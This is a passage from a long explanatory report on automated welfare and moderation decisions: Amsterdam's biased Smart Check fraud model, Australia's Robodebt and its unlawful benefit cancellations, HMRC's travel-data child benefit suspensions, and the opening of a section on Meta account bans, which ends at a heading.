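The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city compared wrong flags as a share of all applicants in each group because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

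The city also ran the test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and meriting investigation in the training data, so the model was less likely to rely on features correlated with nationality.

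After the correction, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened another gap, which the city had not looked for. Even before the correction, the model had wrongly flagged full-time parents at a higher rate than other applicants.

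Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected more broadly that equal treatment of migrants as a whole does not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. The city could test more combinations, but each group would be smaller and its results less reliable.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

The published results for the original model, before the correction, show why the city could not satisfy every definition of fairness. Converted to 1,000 applicants in each group, they look like this:

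| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Merited investigation | 470 | 597 |
| Did not merit investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| All flagged | 346 | 530 |

The high base rates are closer to those in the training data than to those among ordinary applications, but the measures also conflict at lower rates. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were worse off, with 177 wrong flags per 1,000 compared with 137 for Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants also had a higher false positive rate, but their flags were again more likely to be correct (higher precision).

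Suppose the city had achieved its goal exactly, with 137 wrong flags per 1,000 in both groups. With *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate, its measure is:

$$\frac{\text{wrong flags}}{\text{all applicants}} = f\,(1-b)$$

Non-Dutch applicants have a higher base rate in these data, so the same number of wrong flags is spread over fewer innocent people. An innocent non-Dutch applicant would have a 34% chance of being flagged (137 out of 403), compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant (137 out of 530). An innocent non-Dutch applicant could reasonably call this model unfair, even though the city could call it fair.

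Suppose the city instead equalised both the false positive rate and the share of problem cases that the model catches, by applying the Dutch rates to both groups. The model would then rightly flag about 265 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and wrongly flag about 104. Only 28% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants, a wider gap than before. Dutch applicants would also be worse off by the city's own measure, with 137 wrong flags per 1,000 applicants against 104 for non-Dutch applicants.

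The fairness measures would not conflict if the model made no mistakes or if the base rates were equal. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most. The base rates are also open to dispute because they come from investigators' judgments. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference between 470 and 597 comes from that bias, and none of these measures would reveal it.

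### The live pilot

The city told its elected council about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it had planned to start the pilot. It then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. An enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application merited investigation. If it did, a second officer investigated, and an employee from another department made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

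The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. The chance that a flagged application merited investigation barely changed, so the extra flags led to more needless checks. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

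| Who or what screened the applications | Groups with more wrong flags |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals, women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch nationals, men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals, women |

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but might not have fixed the bias. The correction may have overshot when the city used the model on applicants who differed from those in its training data. Chance may also have contributed, since 1,600 applications leave few wrong flags to compare between groups. The comparison with caseworkers is also limited because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

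Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. His team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

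### Did the safeguards work?

Amsterdam's safeguards arguably worked. The city tested its model on live cases, published what it was doing, gave journalists the code and stopped before the system became routine. Parents in the childcare scandal had none of this protection. But the city had cleared the model for use after bias tests, expert reviews and a correction, and the model was dropped only after the live results came in and a politician decided to end it. A city that followed the same procedure but skipped the live measurements could have kept the model.

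The Participation Council and de Zwart think the city should never have tried. De Zwart argues that it is wrong to judge people by data on past behaviour when nobody can predict what they will do. Amnesty International also opposes the use of AI for such decisions. One failed pilot does not prove that every model would fail, but the critics' objection would also apply to a more accurate model. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that audits such systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

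Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on the project, told the Pulitzer Center that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Someone wrongly flagged by that system would receive an unnecessary letter.

When Amsterdam ended the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers' decisions, with the bias the city had measured in them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but has postponed it several times.

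## Australia's automated debts and benefit cancellations

Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay welfare debts, many of which did not exist. The scheme, known as Robodebt, applied fixed rules, like Michigan's MiDAS. A few years later, a second Australian system cancelled benefits unlawfully because nobody had updated it when the law changed.

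### How averaging created a debt

Australia calculates benefits each fortnight, so the amount a person is due depends on when in the year they earned their money. Robodebt's software averaged income as MiDAS had, but over a whole year. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight for the other half. Under a simplified benefit rule, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight. She correctly reports earning nothing during the 13 fortnights she is out of work. But her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which the software averages to $1,000 a fortnight.

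| Each fortnight out of work | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $175 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment adds up to a debt of $5,525, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim unemployment benefits have often moved in and out of work during the year.

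The agency asked people to confirm or correct the figures. If they did not reply, or no longer had payslips from years earlier, it could calculate the debt from the average. Staff could previously ask employers for missing records, but now recipients had to find them. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent member of parliament, described people who "spent years trying to prove they owed nothing".

The government recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. The trade publication Information Age reports that 526,000 people were wrongly accused, which presumably includes some who never paid.

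In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that her debt was unlawful. An average of her earnings could not show what she had earned in a particular fortnight, so it was not enough on its own to establish a debt. The government later refunded the money and agreed to pay $112 million in compensation. In 2025, it agreed to pay another $475 million.

Some people had won on the same point as early as 2017, at a tribunal that hears welfare appeals. The agency did not appeal these rulings to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions. Each ruling therefore cancelled only one person's debt, and the agency kept using the method against everyone else.

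### What officials knew

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, but the proposal that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister, took to Cabinet in 2015 said no new law was necessary. The commission concluded that Morrison had failed to ask why the advice had changed and had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected this finding.

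The Royal Commission referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in corrupt conduct. One was Mark Withnell, whom Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* identifies as a general manager at the agency that ran the scheme. He intentionally misled officials in another department while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. The other was Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary who misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the country's main investigator of complaints against government agencies, during an early inquiry into Robodebt in 2017.

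NACC cleared the other four. It said Morrison failed to see that the advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments. This does not contradict the Royal Commission, since a minister can fail to check a proposal without being corrupt. NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. According to Canberra Daily, NACC said there was too little admissible evidence, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions the two had made during the investigation.

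### The Targeted Compliance Framework

The Royal Commission described the removal of "the human element" as a key factor in the harm Robodebt did. By the time it reported, the Targeted Compliance Framework was already cancelling benefits unlawfully. People on unemployment benefits must agree to a job plan, apply for a set number of jobs and attend appointments. The framework, a system of fixed rules in use since July 2018, penalises those who fail to meet these requirements. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the system, and Services Australia pays the benefits. Contracted private employment providers supervise about 70% of the job seekers.

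A provider that decides someone has missed a requirement without a valid reason can record a demerit. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check that the requirements are suitable. After five within six months, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds the person capable of meeting the requirements, they enter the Penalty Zone, where they lose one week's benefit for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. After the third, Services Australia cancels the benefit, so the person goes four weeks without payments and has to apply again.

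Unlike in Amsterdam, the provider's staff usually make the accusation, and software carries out much of the penalty.

### When the law changed and the software did not

Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the benefit of someone who had repeatedly failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. A Services Australia officer considered the excuse. If the officer rejected it and recorded a third failure, the computer cancelled the payment at once, as the law required.

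On 8 April 2022, an amendment replaced "must" with "may", so officers also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, even if the person had no reasonable excuse. For example, someone might have missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that neither agency had changed its software or procedures. Officers still decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse, but when they recorded the third failure, the computer cancelled the payment without anyone considering whether cancellation was the right response.

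By 4 July 2024, when the department paused these cancellations, the agencies had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 people. Some lost their benefit more than once, so there were 985 cancellations. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but only about 16% of the people using the providers' services.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's overview gives the figure as 964, which is sometimes misread as 9,642 because the mark for footnote 2 comes directly after it. Information Age gives 1,009 because it adds 45 people who lost their benefits automatically after the July pause. Those cancellations should not have happened either, but they came under a different rule, which the department did not pause until 24 September.

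### Why nobody noticed

The department had meant the amendment to support its existing practice, not to change it. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. The lawyers later said they had never designed the wording "to support automation of decisions".

Services Australia nearly caught the problem. In April 2021 it asked the department about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to discuss the removal. Four days later, after a meeting, the department wrote that it expected no changes to processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

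Routine checks were unlikely to find the error either. The department tested its software against its own business rules, which the software followed correctly. Services Australia looked for decisions that the law did not support, but assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance recommends basing such tests on the legislation and repeating them after every change to the system. But the amendment had not led to a software change, so testing only after software changes would not have prompted a new test. The department would also need to retest whenever the law changes.

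Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but did not pause the cancellations until July. It told the Ombudsman about the problem in late November. The department's account says that it "became concerned" in July 2024, ten months after the lawyers' warning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that the position may have been unclear in September 2023, but concluded that the department knew enough to act by March. Continuing the cancellations left job seekers to bear the risk that they were unlawful.

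The 2022 law had also required the head of the department to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding safeguards covering fairness, transparency, privacy and accessibility. The department drafted one but put it on hold after the Robodebt report, saying it wanted the framework to be consistent with new government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have adopted the framework and revised it later.

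### Other faults in the same system

The software also had ordinary programming errors. In April 2020, the department's IT staff found one that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. The department fixed this error and a related one only in August and September 2023, after they had affected an estimated 1,165 people. The fixes caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties against 73 people.

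A timing error probably affected far more people. When the agencies suspend someone's benefit, the person has four weeks to "reconnect", for example by attending a new appointment, before losing it altogether. The software counted the four weeks from the notice of the person's failure instead of the notice explaining how to reconnect, so people had about two days less than the law allowed. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* states that these cancellations generally came too early from December 2020 to December 2025.

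The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, puts the number of cancellations under these rules at more than 80,000 in a single year. A Guardian analysis put the number of people whose benefits the agencies had illegally cancelled at over 300,000. Neither figure shows how many people would have kept their benefit with two more days to respond. But the 964 that the department has counted case by case are clearly only part of the problem.

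In June 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte completed a review of the software for the department. Deloitte could not give any assurance that the system's decisions were sound, and found that the software's logic did not match the law or the policy behind it.

### Contesting a provider's decision

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined how 964 people, all with private providers, had reached the point of cancellation. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported against people in the Penalty Zone, and rejected 27% of them after speaking to the person. These investigations are a normal step before a financial penalty, so this rate is a better indicator of the quality of the flags than an overturn rate based only on people who appeal.

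In many rejections, the person had a good excuse that the provider had missed, ignored or never heard. A medical condition had prevented the person from complying in 21% of rejections, and in another 21% the person had misunderstood the requirement, for instance by turning up at the wrong time. Only 7% involved no failure.

Services Australia's assessments of whether people could meet their requirements show the same problem. It made 3,820 of them between July and September 2024 and found that 51% of those assessed could not do what their job plan required. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was information that the person had not disclosed before or that the provider had not recorded. In the cases the Ombudsman's staff examined, the outcome depended most on how well people could speak for themselves and whether they were willing to discuss their private lives with a stranger.

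Services Australia objected that an assessment does not "overturn" a provider's decision, and the final report changed the wording. The agency also said the draft gave too little attention to people's earlier chances to explain themselves. That is fair in some cases, but it depends on the provider having listened and kept a record, and the Ombudsman found that providers' records were often sparse.

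People had few ways to challenge a flag before it led to a penalty:

- Services Australia does not review demerits. It sends people back to the provider that issued them, or to the department.
- Nobody can appeal the assessment that puts a person in the Penalty Zone.
- People can ask Services Australia to review a suspension or a job plan, and can then go to a tribunal.
- They can also appeal a cancellation, but the standard letter gives no detailed reasons and puts the right of review in small print at the end.

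Officers were supposed to explain appeal rights over the phone, but in one of the four recorded investigations that the Ombudsman's staff viewed, the officer did not.

Payments to people in the Penalty Zone also stop as soon as a failure is recorded, while others first have five working days to respond. Providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 people in 2023–24, but only 6,895 of those people later received a financial penalty. People can recover the suspended money if they reconnect, but may meanwhile be unable to pay for rent or food. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that people in the Penalty Zone ideally get five working days to respond as well.

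The department could not say how many provider decisions people had challenged between July 2022 and July 2024, or what had happened to their complaints. It began recording the outcomes of complaints in March 2025. Providers faced less pressure to explain themselves. When the department had too little data to rate a provider on a measure, its rules gave the provider a "moderate" score, meaning that it met expectations. In the two years to July 2024, the department asked 29 providers to explain inappropriate use of the compliance system, but it sent all of these requests in the last three months.

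### The agencies' replies and compensation

The department accepted all the recommendations in the first report, and Services Australia accepted those that applied to it. In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), the department also accepted the second report's recommendations "as they pertain to the department". Services Australia marked the proposal for five days' notice "not accepted", saying the decision belonged to the department.

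The department reviewed the 964 cases but offered compensation only to people it judged would have kept their benefit if an officer had applied the law properly. It approved 603 people from its own records and asked the other 361 for more information. Only 54 replied, and it approved 37 of them. It approved 11 more after a second search of the records. By December 2025, the department had approved 651 people for a total of $936,124.80, an average of about $1,440, or roughly four weeks of benefits.

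The high success rate among those who replied suggests that some of the 307 who did not reply also had good claims, although people with strong cases were probably more likely to answer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the process unfair because people had to find evidence from up to three years earlier to correct the government's mistake, much as Robodebt had required. The department's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation. They had to apply separately to claim for further losses, such as late fees or loan interest, and nobody had done so by December 2025.

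A wider compensation programme began sending invitations in October 2026. It covers the timing error and some other cancellations. DEWR's *Principles of compensation* acknowledges that "the department was at fault". Under the new rules, a written statement is usually enough to claim the lost benefit, and claims of up to $250 for other losses need little evidence. People still have to apply, and those who suffered stress or anxiety without a related injury or illness generally cannot claim for it.

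### The return of the penalties

In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR announced that human decision-makers would consider each person's circumstances before any benefit was reduced or cancelled for failure to meet the requirements. It also promised to remove automated decisions "where required by law", which would allow them to remain where the law does not require human judgment.

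The department restarted two parts of the system on 26 October 2026. It can again cancel the benefits of people who do not reconnect within four weeks, and suspend the benefits of people who refuse suitable work. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), Simon Duggan, the head of the department, had made the restart conditional on successful testing, software changes and better guidance for staff. The rule behind the 964 cancellations and several others remain paused until the department adds human decision-making and other safeguards. The department expects to bring them back in early 2027.

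Welfare groups that advise the department on the system opposed the restart, saying the department had not answered their questions about unlawful decisions. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, says the agencies can again cancel a benefit without human oversight, even if the person has no income from work. The centre campaigns against these penalties, but its claim is consistent with Duggan's statement, because Duggan promised human decision-making only for the rules that are still paused.

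The Digital Protections Framework was not in force when the penalties returned. DEWR had consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses, more than four years after parliament ordered the department to create the framework.

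## British child benefit stopped on the evidence of travel records

Between August and October 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped paying child benefit to 23,794 people because travel records suggested they had moved abroad. It later accepted that about 60% of them were still entitled to the money. HMRC had tested the scheme the year before but dropped one of the main safeguards before expanding it.

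The monitor was a data match with a fixed rule, as in Robodebt, not a learned model. The Home Office compared HMRC's list of claimants with airline passenger records and returned the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided to open each enquiry and suspend each payment. But the procedure was to suspend payment as soon as an enquiry opened, before the claimant could reply, so this human step offered little protection.

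### How a missing return flight became a suspected emigration

About 6.9 million families receive child benefit, which pays £27.05 a week for a first child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, and payments may stop if they are away for more than eight weeks. They must report a move, and HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. HMRC originally estimated that it lost £10 million to £30 million a year by paying people who had left the UK.

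The UK does not collect border control data when people leave, and the Home Office could not share its data on arrivals through the systems it used for the match. The match relied mainly on the passenger details that airlines send before departure, which show who intends to travel. If someone cancelled at the last minute, the outward journey could stay in the data with no return journey. The match also covered only flights, so a person who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear never to have returned. A departure with no recorded return after 12 weeks counted as a suspected emigration.

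The investigative news site The Detail, which exposed the problem, collected examples in *'Deeply troubling'*. One woman had missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis. One family had turned back at the departure gate when a child had an epileptic seizure. HMRC told Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, that she had moved to Spain, although she had no passport and had never been there. She thought the letter was a scam and ignored it until her benefit did not arrive.

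Northern Ireland residents often fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and cross the open land border, so the British records show only the outward flight. HMRC's chief executive told parliament's Treasury Committee in a September letter that 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants under enquiry were entitled to their benefit (Marks, 2026). That rate, 90%, is far above the rate for the UK as a whole.

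Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs at a January hearing that the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Ireland cases, perhaps too few to reveal the problem (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). This explanation is not very convincing. Across the whole pilot, 46% of the matches HMRC investigated were wrong. If even 70% of the 140 had been wrong, the difference would have been clear to anyone who broke the results down by region.

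### What HMRC changed after the pilot

The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC first removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant having died or already being under enquiry. Experienced staff then searched Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll tax records and removed another 527 people, 12% of all matches, who evidently still worked in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people and eventually judged 2,245 of them ineligible.

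HMRC considered this a success because 61% of the enquiries found an ineligible claim, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks. It also saw the result as support for suspending payments immediately. But even with the payroll check in place, HMRC stopped payments to 1,411 people who were entitled to them.

The match wrongly flagged only about 1% of the entitled people in the sample, but so few claimants had emigrated that nearly half of the matches were wrong. In its equality assessment, HMRC focused on how few recipients would be affected, estimating that the scheme would needlessly include less than 1% of them and give those people a "small additional administrational burden". According to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, officials also called the severity of the harm "minimal" in internal documents.

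For the first full rollout, HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of an enquiry to the end. It had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit, but they were not available in time, so it brought in temporary staff. HMRC thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff, because deciding whether payroll records show a real job in the UK takes judgment. Its public explanation had a different emphasis, with Marks saying that HMRC had excluded the check "in order to streamline the process" (quoted in Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*).

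HMRC also lengthened its letter, from 14 questions in the pilot to 73 questions over 14 pages. Some people who move to Europe keep their right to child benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and HMRC had learned in the pilot that it needed more information to identify them. It sent the new letter, which it had not tested, to everyone whose recorded trip was to the European Economic Area. A British parent back from a week in Spain had to answer questions about nationality, employment, residence and a partner's circumstances. HMRC could not say how many people received the letter but believes it was the majority.

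The third change was unplanned. The pilot covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the data for the rollout went back five years. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the Home Office was matching claimants at about the same rate as before. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question a claim for a child who had not been born at the time of the supposed absence.

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week at first, then several thousand a week from late September. By mid-October it knew from the volume of calls that it needed to act, but it opened its largest weekly batch, 5,240 enquiries, in the week beginning 20 October. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. Temporary staff, now trained to do a simpler payroll check, cleared 5,327 people by mid-November, and HMRC automatically restored those people's payments. Others could confirm by phone,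 without documents, that they were still eligible.

HMRC backdated the payments but could not calculate how long people had gone without them. It had completed 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, when roughly 1,000 entitled people were still waiting.

### Why fewer of the matches were right

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including people cleared by the payroll check.

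| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Judged ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Moving the payroll check cannot by itself explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both columns include the people the check cleared. In the rollout these people lost payments before they were cleared, whereas in the pilot they never lost a payment.

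HMRC attributes the fall to the phone calls, which required less evidence than the pilot had. It also says that doubtful cases were decided in claimants' favour under the simpler payroll check. If so, some of the people cleared by that check may really have emigrated. The longer look-back may also have produced more bad matches, but the published figures do not separate these effects.

The number of ineligible people is uncertain too, because HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who did not reply. By the end of December it had judged only about 1,000 people ineligible, with 10,000 cases still open. By February it had judged 9,600 ineligible. Marks had told MPs in January that in 5,600 open cases the claimant had not responded to any contact and "is deemed to have left the country". A failure to reply is better evidence here than it was in Michigan, since someone who has emigrated may never see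 the letter, but Pearson ignored her letter without having emigrated. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later reversed on appeal.

### Four published figures for the same mistake

Four different figures for the number of wrongly suspended claimants have circulated since January 2026. They differ in date and in whom they include.

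| Published figure | Date of the count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 71% (17,048) | End of December 2025 | People reported as eligible, inflated by a recording error |
| About 13,700 (58%) | February 2026 | People confirmed eligible, after correction |
| 59% (14,156) | April 2026 | People confirmed eligible or cleared by the payroll check |
| "Over 8000" | April 2026 | Apparently the 8,829 confirmed eligible in other ways |

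Marks gave MPs the 71% figure in January. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of the letter he sent them in March, explains that HMRC had mistakenly included cases it had assessed but never opened. The corrected figure for December is about 12,800, or 54%. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, still cited the old figure of "over 70%" when it announced an inquiry into the scheme.

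At the same January hearing, Marks said that HMRC had found just under 5% of claimants non-compliant. This figure was also a misleading guide to the final result, because HMRC settled eligible cases much faster than ineligible ones. Marks did warn the committee that it would probably end up between 30% and 50%.

The smallest figure comes from the National Audit Office's press release for the audit, which said that HMRC had suspended the payments of "over 8000 genuine, eligible claimants". This seems to leave out the 5,327 people cleared by the payroll check, whose payments HMRC had also stopped. Including them raises the total from 8,829, which is 37% of the suspensions, to 14,156, which is a majority. The difference matters because HMRC had told the public in the autumn of 2025 that it was "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly".

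By 27 July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the cases and confirmed about 14,400 people (61%) as eligible. HMRC uses the same category for fraud and for forgetting to report a move, so the other 9,300 people did not necessarily commit fraud.

### £60 million saved and £3,200 paid

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, roughly one in 280 of those it had wrongly suspended. The average payment was about £63.

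The compensation and savings figures measure different things. Entitled families got their missing benefit back, so compensation covered only further losses and distress. The savings average about £6,300 per ineligible claim, which is more than four years of benefit for one child, so they probably include several years of payments per family. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year.

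HMRC cited the low compensation and small number of complaints as signs that claimants had not fared too badly. But people had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress, and the complaint figures did not separate this scheme from HMRC's other child benefit checks. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout, almost one for every person whose benefit was suspended. It had set no targets for how claimants were treated, and its forecast return of £14 for every £1 spent did not count the time or money claimants lost because of the scheme.

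### Who approved the changes

At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the payroll check and lengthen the letter. HMRC told its internal auditors that the staff had "felt empowered" to decide this themselves. The scheme had no Senior Responsible Owner, the named official who normally answers for a British government project, and no committee had to approve the move from pilot to full operation. The auditors found in December 2025 that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the changes.

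The outside check was on data sharing between departments. A board led by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury carries it out under the Digital Economy Act, the law that allowed HMRC to use the travel data. HMRC showed the board the pilot results in April 2025 and asked in June to make the arrangement permanent. Final approval came in July, two months after the workshop, and HMRC had not mentioned the changes to the board. The board therefore relied on a pilot with a safeguard that HMRC had already decided to move.

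HMRC considered the payroll check an internal matter because it took place after the Home Office had shared the data. The board agreed that it did not supervise departments' enquiries, but said it would expect to hear about major changes after a pilot. The Home Office had advised HMRC from the start that travel data could not establish residence on its own. Each body could defend its own role, but none had to ask what would happen to entitled families without the payroll check. Marks, as head of HMRC, later apologised to MPs and called the decision the wrong judgment. The board now asks departments every year to declare major changes made after a pilot.

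### The March 2026 redesign and what has happened since

HMRC started opening enquiries again in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to reply before it suspends payments, and another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC has restored the payroll check at the start of the process. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel records to the data match, and HMRC removes cases where a Northern Ireland resident travelled to Ireland or where the child was born after the absence. It asks most people for two kinds of evidence, travel documents and bank statements, instead of four. Since April, they have been able to submit this evidence online.

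The month's notice probably protects more people than the payroll check does. The check cannot help parents who are self-employed or have no job, and in the first rollout it cleared only 38% of the people who turned out to be eligible. Advice groups told HMRC that a month was still tight because HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive. They also suggested asking people whether they had actually travelled.

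At first HMRC opened only 50 cases a week, and a separate team checked all of them. A new working group led by directors now oversees its child benefit enquiries. In his September letter, Marks accepted all of the auditors' recommendations and announced that the scheme was operating normally again. By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding nearly half of the claimants in the closed cases ineligible.

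Marks compared this with 39% in the first rollout, but the new process removes people with payroll evidence before it opens an enquiry. Excluding the 5,327 people cleared that way from the first rollout's figures raises its rate to about 51%. The redesign has spared many people a suspension, but these numbers do not show that the remaining enquiries are better targeted. The new rate may still rise, because ineligible cases took longer to close in the first rollout.

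The Public Accounts Committee invited evidence until 3 July for its inquiry and planned to question senior HMRC officials (*HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, 2026). The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most other benefits, is considering using the same travel data.

In 2024 HMRC forecast savings of £350 million over five years, but it now expects to save less. To make up part of the difference, it is discussing with the Home Office whether to search a longer period for absences. Marks promised safeguards this time, including excluding absences that ended before the family was awarded child benefit.

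## Meta's account bans and independent appeals in Europe

HMRC eventually let families restore their child benefit by confirming over the phone that they were still eligible. People who lose a Facebook or Instagram account often can't reach anyone at Meta, and many never learn which post caused the ban. In the EU they can take the dispute to an independent body, but Meta rarely sends that body the evidence it needs to judge a ban.

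### Strikes and immediate bans

Meta disables accounts for repeated violations or for a single severe one. When it removes a post, it may also give the account a strike, which expires after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning, and later ones bring restrictions. Meta disables the account when its strikes reach a set number, with a separate limit for severe strikes. Meta applies these limits as a fixed rule, but the strikes can come from machine-learning models, matches with a list of banned material or human reviewers. A mistaken flag that leads Meta to remove a single post can therefore count towards a ban months later.

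Meta can ban an account for a single violation that it considers egregious, such as a post containing child sexual exploitation or a credible threat of violence. The person gets no earlier warning, so they can lose their account over one wrong flag.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) gives the fullest public description of both routes. Meta created the Board to review its moderation decisions, and this was the Board's first ruling on a permanent ban. The Board found Meta's own explanations scattered and partly contradictory. On one page, Meta wrote that a user may lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, and on another that this happens only after ten.

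The penalties also differ between the platforms. Facebook suspends repeat offenders for increasing periods before it bans them. Instagram bars accounts from livestreaming or stops recommending them to other users, but never suspends them temporarily for breaking the rules. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can livestream, so many people would barely notice losing that ability, which is the main penalty before a permanent ban.

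### Bans that Meta reversed

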